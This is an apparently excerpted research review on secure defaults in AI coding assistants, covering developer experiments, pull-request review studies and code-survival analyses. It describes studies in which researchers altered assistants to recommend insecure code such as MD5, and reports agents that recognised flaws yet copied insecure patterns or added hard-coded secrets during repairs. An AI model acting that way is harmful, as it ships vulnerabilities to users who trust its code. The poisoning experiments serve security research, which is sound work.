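Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of them, the developers used an imitation of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5. The researchers tested whether security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions and official password guidelines would protect developers from this advice. These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32 per cent of those told that the assistant's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak version. They wrongly believed it was secure, many of them confidently.

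If the four conditions had equal numbers, at most 57 people could have received a notice, so the 32 per cent represents at most 18 people and perhaps as few as six. The 68 per cent who didn't accept a weak version is close to the 73 per cent who improved their code after a warning in the earlier experiment with a programming library, although the tasks were different.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, to write code that encrypted data, queried a database and looked up an internet address. One group had a tool that generates code from a description, as ChatGPT does, another had a completion tool, and a third had no tool. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code.

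Developers using the generation tool accepted the altered code in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and their finished code was vulnerable in 70 to 100 per cent. With the completion tool, the finished code was vulnerable in 30 to 80 per cent of cases. If the groups were the same size, each had only ten people, so one person's decision changed a result by ten percentage points. The highest vulnerability rate with the generation tool was above the highest acceptance rate, so some developers who rejected the insecure suggestion still wrote vulnerable code.

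The researchers had also surveyed 238 people, mostly students, who tended to trust completion tools more than generation tools. In the laboratory, however, the generation tool led to more insecure code. One possible reason is that a completion tool may list several settings for a function, so the developer has to pick one, while a generation tool returns a finished block with the settings already chosen.

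### Telling developers to use AI, to be secure, or both

In those experiments, the researchers chose what the assistant offered. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, let developers use ordinary assistants and varied the instructions instead. They hired 80 freelancers between February and June 2024 to build the registration page from the Bonn password experiments, and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. If a submission left passwords unprotected, the researchers asked for a secure version. The table gives the average security scores out of seven before and after that request, and the number of first submissions that scored at least six, the level that matches industry practice.

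| Instruction | First submission | Final submission | First submissions scoring six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4 of 19 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0 of 19 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 | 9 of 20 |

(Two developers whose pages didn't work are missing from the counts.)

Asking for security raised the scores significantly, with or without the instruction to use AI. The group told only to use AI scored lowest, but the difference between it and the group given no instruction could be due to chance. Of the 14 people in the AI group who used an assistant and finished a working page, 12 first submitted code that left passwords unprotected. The researchers collected the finished code but not the conversations with the assistants, so it is unclear whether the assistants left out the hashing or the developers removed it.

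Many of these developers could do better when asked. In the two groups without a security instruction, 32 people first submitted code that left passwords unprotected, and 16 of them reached six points after the request. Across all groups, six of the 41 people who received the request refused to change anything, and several of them believed that Base64 had protected the passwords.

Yardim and colleagues conclude that assistants improve password storage when developers also receive a security instruction. In the group told to use AI and to store passwords securely, eight of the 13 people who used an assistant scored six on their first attempt, compared with one of the seven who didn't. But people chose whether to follow the AI instruction. The other six non-users submitted unprotected passwords despite being told to store them securely, so they may have read the instructions less carefully.

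The paper also credits AI with raising scores above those of the freelancers in the Bonn group's earlier experiment. That is doubtful for the group without instructions, because only one of its four secure first submissions came from someone who had used an assistant.

Three of the 80 freelancers ended up with MD5. When an assistant recommended MD5 in the 2025 experiment, about a third of the developers accepted a weak version even after a notice. The samples differ, but both consist of freelancers storing passwords, and the gap suggests that the recommendation changed what many of them did.

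### Secure suggestions that students dropped

Between August and November 2023, Yardim and colleagues ran an experiment with 21 computer science students that is more informative about acceptance. They recorded the students' screens, so they could compare what an assistant suggested with what the student handed in. Only eight students got the page working, and the rest failed mainly because of trouble with the database. Only two students submitted code that scored six or more.

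Several of the others had received a secure suggestion. ChatGPT gave one student bcrypt code with a salt, but the student couldn't import the bcrypt library, told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible, and asked again how to hash a password. The new answer used SHA-256, a fast hash, with no salt, and the student scored two. Another student turned down bcrypt in favour of "pure Java", got a salted SHA-256 hash and scored five. Both had been told to store passwords securely. The recordings show that students who abandoned secure libraries usually did so after an import or configuration error, not because they thought the rules prohibited libraries.

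Two more students ignored advice they hadn't asked for. One wanted help validating passwords, and ChatGPT's reply mentioned bcrypt among several suggestions for making the page work. The student used all of them except bcrypt. The other read that passwords should be hashed and salted, but kept trying to get the page to work.

One of the two successful students copied a complete bcrypt example, including its salt, but the interview showed that this student did not know what a salt was. The other already knew about hashing, read a security organisation's guidance that recommended Argon2, and asked Microsoft Copilot for code that used it. That solution received the maximum score of seven.

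If the assistant only mentions bcrypt in an explanation, the secure choice is closer to opt-in than to a default, because the student has to turn it into code. A complete example that runs is closer to a default. But if the example needs a library that won't install, the student has to do extra work to keep the secure version, while the assistant will supply a weaker one on request.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and the balance may have changed. A coding agent can now install the library itself, a step some students could not complete. Current assistants also often choose a slow hash without being asked, so repeating the freelancer experiment might produce much higher first scores. Yardim and colleagues reply that habits change more slowly than tools. That is plausible for developers' habit of checking code, but less so for their scores, which also depend on what the assistant writes.

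### With an assistant and without one

Other experiments compare developers who have an assistant with developers who work alone. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), an early example by Neil Perry and colleagues, used OpenAI's Codex model. Developers with the assistant wrote more vulnerabilities in most tasks and were more likely to rate their insecure answers as secure. In *Lost at C* (2022), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked students to program a shopping list in C and randomly gave some of them AI suggestions. Owura Asare and colleagues later studied GitHub Copilot with two C tasks, writing a sign-in function and a harder task, processing transactions.

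Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They randomly assigned developers to the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI, and told all of them to pay attention to security. Mousavi and colleagues had each developer do one task with Copilot and another without it.

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Security of code written with the assistant |
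|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Worse in most tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most 10 per cent more serious bugs |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Better on the harder task, no effect on the easier one |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | No significant difference |
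| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Gemini, free or paid | No significant difference |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each measures the assistant against whatever the participants could do alone. Let *p* be the secure share of the code they write without help. Using the earlier formula for accepted code, the effect of having an assistant is

*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*f* − *p*.

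Suppose that half of an assistant's code is secure, and that developers fix 10 per cent of the insecure half and break 10 per cent of the secure half. The secure share of accepted code is then still 50 per cent. The assistant lowers that share by 20 points for developers who would have reached 70 per cent alone, and raises it by 20 points for those who would have reached 30 per cent. Developers treat the suggestions the same way in both cases, so we can't tell directly from these experiments how readily people accept code.

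The tasks differ as well. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (2026) stresses that the conditions in which people write code affect its security. Jost and colleagues gave each working program one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version, and the differences could be due to chance. Averages like these can also hide opposite or uneven effects on the separate weaknesses.

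| Weakness | Share of programs without AI | Share of programs with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 76% |
| Requests forged by another site | 96% | 95% |
| Poorly checked input | 83% | 84% |

Insecure password storage fell by more than half, from 19 of 47 programs to 17 of 91. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but this was the largest of five, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. Gemini helped most with passwords and SQL injection, and hardly at all with cross-site scripting. Veracode found a similar split when it tested models working without developers, which suggests that secure code from Gemini reached the finished programs. The evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded what Gemini wrote, and participants reported using only about 57 per cent of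 its suggestions.

Mousavi and colleagues used a stricter standard. Their participants connected a program to a server and then gave another program access to a user's Gmail account. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, so a count of secure solutions could not have shown any effect. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail task working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it. All of the working versions had security flaws, so Copilot roughly doubled the number of insecure programs that ran.

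### What developers ask for

Such results arise partly because developers seldom mention security to the assistant. Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro between November 2025 and January 2026. The engineers could build part of a website, start a new project or fix a faulty program, and none of the written tasks mentioned security. None of the engineers included security requirements in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed security in an interview.

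Only two of the 14 participants noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that Gemini's code for editing a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned that the server could be overloaded, a risk he hadn't considered. The two had different levels of experience, and experience didn't predict who would miss a flaw. One engineer said he was satisfied with the code for the study but wouldn't be in his job, so the low stakes may explain some of the missed problems.

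Although the participants in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment knew that the researchers would assess security, only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still accepted any server's certificate, with a note that this needed changing before real use, and Copilot fixed it when the developer asked for a second look. The other participant asked for a security review and received sensible recommendations, but did not change the code.

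A secure default would matter most to developers who never ask for security and would add little for those who ask early and specifically. Perry and colleagues found that people who put more work into their requests were more likely to end up with secure answers.

### From insecure code to secure code

There is reason to expect developers to accept secure code. They seem to judge suggestions mainly by whether they work, and bcrypt and MD5 both pass a login test, so a developer who doesn't notice MD5 has no obvious reason to notice bcrypt. The student who copied a salt without knowing what it was shows that people can accept protection they don't understand. Developers also accept other kinds of suggestions from assistants. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a security researcher who found that assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and that developers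 install such a package once somebody has registered the name.

Developers may be less willing to accept secure code because it is often harder to use. It may need an extra library, reject input that a test expects it to accept, or run more slowly. For the students who replaced bcrypt, it was the less convenient option. Researchers who alter an assistant to suggest insecure code can pick an example that runs immediately, so developers may accept it as much for convenience as out of trust. Visible security changes may also attract more scrutiny from colleagues. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged agents' security-related pull requests less often than their other pull requests.

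The earlier formula needs both *f*, the fraction of insecure code that developers fix, and *b*, the fraction of secure code that they break. Experiments with insecure suggestions measure only *f*, because they contain no secure code to break. Oh and colleagues' results imply that *f* was no more than about 10 to 30 per cent with the generation tool, since developers accepted the rest of the insecure code. As an example, *f* could be 20 per cent and a new default could raise the secure share of an assistant's output by 30 percentage points.

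| Secure code that developers break (*b*) | Rise in the secure share of accepted code |
|---|---|
| None | 24 points |
| 20 per cent | 18 points |
| 50 per cent | 9 points |

The last row is plausible for code that needs a difficult library. Six of the students who tried to protect passwords got a recommendation or code for a slow, salted hash from an assistant. Two kept it at full strength, one weakened it slightly, two switched to SHA-256 and one never got it working. Six people are too few for a usable estimate, and an agent that installs libraries might reduce the losses. But the inference is much safer for a secure version that runs straight away than for one that needs setting up.

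### Safer results from a search engine

The closest randomised test of a secure default used a search engine. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, gave 218 developers three short encryption tasks in Java and a search box for finding help. The search box used Google's normal ranking for some developers, while for the rest it ranked pages with secure code higher and pages with insecure code lower. The developers didn't know about the change and could still open any result, so the ranking was a default in much the same sense as an assistant's unprompted output.

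The new ranking cut insecure pages from 69 to 17 per cent of the results and from 84 per cent to about a third of the pages that developers opened. It had much less effect on the code they submitted. Developers who searched less than the median solved an average of about 1.6 of the three tasks securely with either ranking. Those who searched more averaged about 1.6 with the normal ranking and 1.9 with the new one.

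The safer ranking raised the secure share of the search results by more than 50 percentage points, and the secure share of submitted solutions by about 10 points among participants who searched more. The effect on submissions grew significantly with the number of searches, but the average effect across all participants was small and could be due to chance. Participants chose how much to search, so those who searched more may have differed in other ways.

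Search results are a weaker default than code from an assistant, because a developer has to open a page, choose an example and adapt it, and can also write the code without searching. When an agent writes directly into the project, much less of an improvement could be lost before it reaches the finished program. Fischer and colleagues' findings are still a reason not to assume that developers keep every improvement in what they see.

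### A default for accessibility

An experiment on accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a website, comes closer to testing an assistant's default. In *CodeA11y* (2025), Mowar and colleagues built an assistant that writes accessible code even when the developer hasn't asked for it. Twenty students, most of them unfamiliar with accessibility standards, edited websites with this assistant and with GitHub Copilot. The researchers renamed their assistant and described it as general-purpose so that the students wouldn't guess its purpose.

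The researchers scored each feature, apparently out of two. The average score for labelling form fields was 0.5 with Copilot and 1.5 with the other assistant, and the average for making buttons easy to see rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The students were about equally satisfied with both assistants. When asked whether either assistant had introduced them to new coding practices, only four of the 20 students mentioned accessibility, so most had apparently submitted better code without noticing why it was better.

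The average score for image descriptions, which blind users rely on, rose from 0.1 to 0.7 but was still lower than the other scores. The assistant can't always know what an image is for, so even with a good default, the developer has to write or correct the description. In the researchers' earlier study of Copilot, some students left the description blank or deleted the labels for form fields.

The new assistant also pointed out existing errors and reminded students to finish incomplete code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the default. Each comparison seems to involve only about ten students per assistant. A form label is also easier to keep than bcrypt, because it needs no library and can't lock anyone out.

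Mousavi and colleagues' experiment includes a comparable security default, though in Java rather than Copilot. Java's standard tools for encrypted connections check that a trusted authority has approved the server's certificate. Of the 44 developers, 41 kept this check, and the other three replaced it with code that accepts any certificate. Developers must add a separate check that the certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach, and none of the 44 did. The difference is large, but the researchers didn't assign the two checks at random, and they had set up the machines so that the default check would succeed. More developers might have removed it in a project where it blocked the connection.

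### Which causes fit the evidence

Inattention is the best-supported explanation for why developers accept the code they are offered. Bappy and colleagues watched 14 engineers, 12 of whom missed the unstated security problems. Only two of Yardim and colleagues' 21 students checked every piece of code before using it. The accessibility results suggest that inattention can also lead developers to keep good code. Inattention doesn't explain why some developers accept a suggestion after being told it is insecure.

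Effort clearly matters too, but it doesn't always favour the default. Copying an assistant's code is easier than writing an alternative, which favours the first version offered. But if that version causes an error, asking for a replacement is easier than repairing it. A developer whose program won't start has to act, unlike an employee who stays enrolled in a pension plan by doing nothing.

The evidence that developers treat the code as advice is mixed. Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, yet some of them copied such suggestions anyway. The developers who accepted weak code after a notice seem to have trusted the assistant, since they considered the code secure. One participant in Jost and colleagues' experiment said they trusted Gemini because they didn't know enough about security to recognise insecure code. Participants with security experience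 scored no higher than the others, but those with more programming experience wrote significantly safer code, and several said they checked Gemini's output against what they knew.

Some participants did put security off. One student said he was concentrating on getting the page to work, and others said they would have stored passwords securely in a real job. None of the experiments followed participants long enough to see whether they would have returned to security. After the freelancers' deadline had effectively passed, 35 of 41 revised their work when the researchers asked. This suggests that most had no strong objection to secure storage, but they could have either overlooked it or put it off.

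None of these experiments tested whether developers come to feel that an assistant's code is their own. They might feel this more strongly about code from an agent, which is already in the project when they first read it, than about code suggested in a chat window.

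## What review and later changes do to accepted code

After a developer accepts a sign-up page written by an agent, the code can still change. The developer may edit it, an automatic scan may flag it, and a colleague may review it before the team merges it. Later, somebody may fix a weakness that the earlier checks missed, or loosen a protection that gets in the way. A secure default loses some of its benefit if these steps remove the protections it added, or if they would have fixed the code anyway had the agent written it insecurely.

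*SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real users' sessions with coding agents, reports that about 60 per cent of the agents' output survived into commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The figure covers all code, so it doesn't show whether users dropped secure code more or less often than insecure code.

Some changes reach the main version without human review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that altered both a program and the files that control how it runs on a server. Between 43 and 56 per cent of them were merged without human review. Among outside contributors with no special privileges, the odds of human review were 64 per cent lower for agents. If such a change also alters the project's automatic checks, passing them afterwards proves little.

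### Reviewing agents' security changes

Most research on how projects review agents' work uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by the coding agents OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Researchers often use the subset of 33,596 pull requests to projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. These date from December 2024 to mid-2025, so the agents ran on older models than today's.

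For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues searched these pull requests for security terms and used an AI model to remove false matches, leaving 675. They then ran Semgrep, a program that looks for insecure patterns in code, on each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 cases, the change added at least one finding. The most common was an inefficient search pattern, which can overload a server. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for each agent.

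| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new Semgrep finding |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Projects merged 64 per cent of the requests with a new finding and 61 per cent of those without, counting only requests they had decided on. If reviewers accept secure and insecure changes at the same rate, the insecure share is the same in merged code as in proposed code, so review neither adds to nor reduces the benefit of a secure default.

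Projects gave no explanation for 39 per cent of the rejected requests and closed another 12 per cent because nobody had worked on them. About 10 per cent would have introduced bugs or broken other programs. None of the researchers' 14 categories of rejection reasons was specifically for new security weaknesses, although some of the bugs may have been security weaknesses.

These figures may understate what reviewers did. If a reviewer spotted a weakness and the agent fixed it before the final version, a comparison of the first and last versions would show nothing. Semgrep also misses weaknesses it has no rule for, and some of its findings are harmless.

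Siddiq and colleagues took a larger sample from the same collection. They read 2,598 candidate pull requests and kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was security. Projects merged 61.5 per cent of the security pull requests they had closed, compared with 77.3 per cent of the agents' other pull requests. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security pull requests and about seven minutes for the rest.

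This could be bad for secure defaults if reviewers resist security changes. But security requests also tended to be bigger, judging by the length of their descriptions, which the researchers used as a rough measure of size.

| Length of description | Security requests merged | Other requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

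Three-quarters of the security pull requests had long descriptions. If the non-security requests had the same mix of description lengths, projects would have merged about 66 per cent of them, so length accounts for roughly 11 points of the 16-point gap in merge rates. The mix of agents also matters, because projects merged about 86 per cent of Codex's requests whether or not they concerned security, and Codex wrote most of the non-security requests but relatively few of the security ones. Among human-written pull requests in the same projects, the gap was only 4 points.

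Siddiq and colleagues didn't scan the code, so their results don't show whether the longer reviews removed any weaknesses. An ordinary feature that happens to use bcrypt probably wouldn't count as a security request, so the study is a better guide to how projects treat dedicated security work than to how they treat secure code that an assistant writes by default.

### Changes merged without discussion

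In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran studied 4,762 of the agents' pull requests to Python projects, all merged or rejected without any comments. Codex had written 4,557 of them. The researchers counted Semgrep findings in each project before and after the change. To do this for rejected requests, they merged the change into their own copy of the project.

The researchers concluded that a change's effect on security did not influence whether it was accepted. But 98.5 per cent of the pull requests left the number of security findings unchanged, so only about 70 could have revealed an influence. A request that fixed one weakness and added another was counted as having no effect. Projects had also accepted nearly 96 per cent of Codex's requests, which left few rejections to compare. The result is consistent with reviewers ignoring security, but a preference for secure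 code would also be hard to detect in this sample.

Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) have planned a study, *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, that should give a clearer answer. They intend to scan the intermediate versions of each pull request as well as the first and last, which would show weaknesses that appear and disappear during review. They have not yet reported results.

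### Agents' code and people's code after merging

Researchers disagree about whether agents contribute less secure code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the added lines of AIDev pull requests for text patterns linked to eight types of weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 per cent of agents' requests and 4.6 per cent of people's. The patterns include weak hash functions, so they might catch MD5, but none covers passwords stored as plain text.

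*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found the opposite result. The study followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and ran Semgrep before and after each commit. Per line of code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as people did, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. In *SWE-chat*, "vibe-coded" commits, which an agent wrote more or less alone, had 3.8 times as many findings as commits written only by people.

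The studies cover different periods and projects and measure different things. Kraishan checked whether a request contained any suspicious pattern, while Xia and Miller counted findings per line. People also choose which jobs to give an agent, and some of the code labeled human probably came from an assistant that left no trace. These comparisons therefore can't isolate the agent's effect.

### How long the code lasts

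A secure default helps for longer if nobody rewrites the code. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, 76 per cent of agents' lines and 66 per cent of people's were still unchanged at the end of the study. But the agents' lines tended to be newer, so they had had less time to change. After adjusting for this and for differences between projects, Xia and Miller found no significant difference between agents' and people's lines.

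Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed nearly 650,000 lines of code for at least five months, from merging until the end of 2025. They weighted every pull request equally so that a few enormous ones would not dominate. By this measure, later commits changed or deleted 24 per cent of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 38 per cent of Devin's and 35 per cent of those written by people. Half of the changed lines had lasted more than about 40 days.

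*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tests how much such results depend on the method. Code from the four supervised agents generally lasted longer than people's code under every reasonable method the researchers used. Devin's result depended on whether they accounted for the fact that lines in the same project often change together. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code appeared to change sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses. When they accounted for lines changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference.

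Much agent-written code therefore stays in place for months. A line that stays unchanged may still be insecure, and changes to the code around it can make even a secure line ineffective.

### How long the flaws last

The largest study of flaws, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. Using Semgrep, it found 22,687 security issues, spread over fewer than 2 per cent of the commits. The assistants introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

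Liu and colleagues then looked for each flaw in the latest version of its project and found that 22.7 per cent remained. This figure covers flaws of all kinds, and about nine in ten were untidy code, such as unused variables. The researchers don't give a separate rate for security flaws. Their method also missed about a fifth of the surviving flaws in a sample they checked by hand.

About the same share of flaws survived among those less than three months old (21 per cent) as among those more than nine months old (23 per cent). This may be because developers fix most flaws soon or not at all, although the older flaws may also have come from different kinds of projects. Individual cases vary widely. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database command that an attacker might have been able to alter, and the maintainer rewrote the code several weeks later. In December 2024, Devin wrote a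 web request with no time limit, which could leave the program waiting forever, and the request was still there when the researchers checked.

Review may affect how long flaws last. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that defects introduced by AI persist longer and spread to more files when review is shallow. Xia and Miller found that the maintenance a project's agent-written code needed relative to its human-written code was about 6 per cent higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. Both results are correlations, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

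The evidence on repairs is less certain. In Xia and Miller's study, security fixes changed agents' lines at 1.2 times the rate for people's lines, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.75. Serious findings were 1.5 times as common for agents, so repairs may or may not be keeping pace with findings.

### When a later change removes a protection

A team can also lose a protection it had. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) defines a security regression, in code that an AI model repairs repeatedly, as a check that passes before a repair and fails after it. For example, a model asked to fix a storage configuration might reorganise it and leave one of two storage areas unencrypted. The configuration could still work, so a developer who only wanted the error to go away would have no reason to look further.

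The usual tests may not reveal such a loss. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which agents' code passed its checks but was insecure. In 52 of them, the agent's repair added a new weakness. Ten of those repairs put a password, key or similar secret directly into the program, often beside login code that was otherwise correct. Because the researchers selected only failures, these numbers don't show how often repairs go wrong.

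Nobody seems to have measured how often developers deliberately loosen a secure default after merging it. On the sign-up page, for example, a team might lower bcrypt's work factor because logins are slow, or accept shorter passwords because users complain.

Code that stays in a project can also influence what agents write next. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents wrote safer code when the surrounding code was secure than when it was insecure. The average gap was 7.8 per cent for the server side of applications and 35.4 per cent for C and C++ projects. The agents could identify the flaw in at least 64 per cent of cases but copied the insecure pattern anyway, often citing the existing style. The effect of a secure default might therefore grow as secure code becomes an example for later code.

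### From the tool's output to the code that developers keep

A simple formula combines what the assistant writes with what developers write instead. Let *e* be the insecure share of the assistant's output, *a* the share of that output that developers keep, and *h* the insecure share of the code they write when they don't keep it. The insecure share of the resulting code is

*q* = *ae* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

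Suppose that a new default reduces *e* from 0.40 to 0.26, a cut of about a third, like the fall in scanner findings in Andročec's experiment. Developers keep 80 per cent of the output, and 30 per cent of what they write instead is insecure. (All these inputs are invented.) Then

*q* = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.38 before the change, and

*q* = 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.268 after it.

Because developers replace a fifth of the assistant's output, a 14-point improvement in that output becomes an 11.2-point improvement in the code they end up with. The value of *h* affects how much of the code is insecure but not the size of the improvement, because developers replace the same share before and after the change.

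This assumes that they keep secure and insecure suggestions equally often. If a secure suggestion needs a library that won't install, they may keep it less often. Let *a*ₛ be the share of secure suggestions that they keep and *a*ᵢ the share of insecure ones, and let *h*ₛ and *h*ᵢ be the insecure shares of the code that replaces each kind. Then

*q* = *e*[*a*ᵢ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ] + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*ₛ)*h*ₛ.

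The table keeps *a*ᵢ at 80 per cent and *h*ᵢ at 30 per cent and varies the other two.

| Secure suggestions kept | Insecure share of what replaces them | *q* before | *q* after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 38.0% | 26.8% | 11.2 points |
| 60% | 30% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 10.4 points |
| 40% | 30% | 45.2% | 35.7% | 9.5 points |
| 60% | 80% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 7.6 points |
| 40% | 80% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 5.3 points |

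Rejecting secure suggestions does little harm if developers usually write something secure in their place, but much more if they replace bcrypt with a fast hash, as some of the students did. So the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to predict the benefit of a default.

Review and later repairs reduce the improvement further if they catch insecure code. For example, if reviewers fixed a quarter of the insecure code both before and after the change, the improvement would fall from 11.2 points to 8.4.

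### Which of these numbers researchers have measured

The insecure share of an assistant's output (*e*) is the best-measured input, though mostly on tasks chosen to be risky. The low rates found by Kraishan and by Liu and colleagues are probably closer to the rate in everyday work, although both come from simple scans of code that had already reached a pull request or a commit.

The 60 per cent in *SWE-chat* is a reasonable starting point for the share of output that developers keep (*a*), but it doesn't distinguish secure from insecure code. Laboratory experiments have measured how often developers accept code that researchers made insecure, but nobody has measured the shares of secure code (*a*ₛ) and insecure code (*a*ᵢ) kept by the same developers on the same tasks.

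The least certain input is *h*, which describes the code developers write after rejecting a suggestion. That code may be better than their usual code if they rejected the suggestion because they saw a flaw, or worse if they only wanted something that ran. Experiments have measured the code of developers who had no assistant, and several of the GitHub studies include code by people, but neither isolates code written after a rejection. To measure *h*, researchers would need to record each suggestion and what replaced it.

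### Pension losses and code losses

In the pension study by Choi and colleagues, which used years of records, only about a quarter of the apparent increase in saving from automatic enrolment lasted. In the first row of the table, 80 per cent of the improvement remains, but that figure is based on an invented acceptance rate and leaves out review and later changes, so the comparison isn't evidence that secure defaults last better.

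Some of the losses are similar for pensions and code. A team that starts with insecure code may fix it later, just as employees under opt-in enrollment kept joining the plan. Withdrawing money from a pension is more like removing a protection from the code.

The comparison with pensions also fails because fixing half of a program's weaknesses may leave it almost as easy to break into, whereas half a pension is worth about half as much as a whole one. An attacker may need only one weakness. If a program has ten places where a weakness could occur, and each independently has a 38 per cent chance of being insecure, the chance that the program has at least one weakness is 99.2 per cent. Reducing the probability at each place to 26.8 per cent lowers that chance only to 95.6 per cent. The 11.2-point reduction at each place therefore increases the share of programs with no weakness by only 3.6 points.

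An employee who joins a pension plan a year late can make up the contributions they missed, but a team that switches to bcrypt after a thief has copied its database can't protect the passwords already taken.
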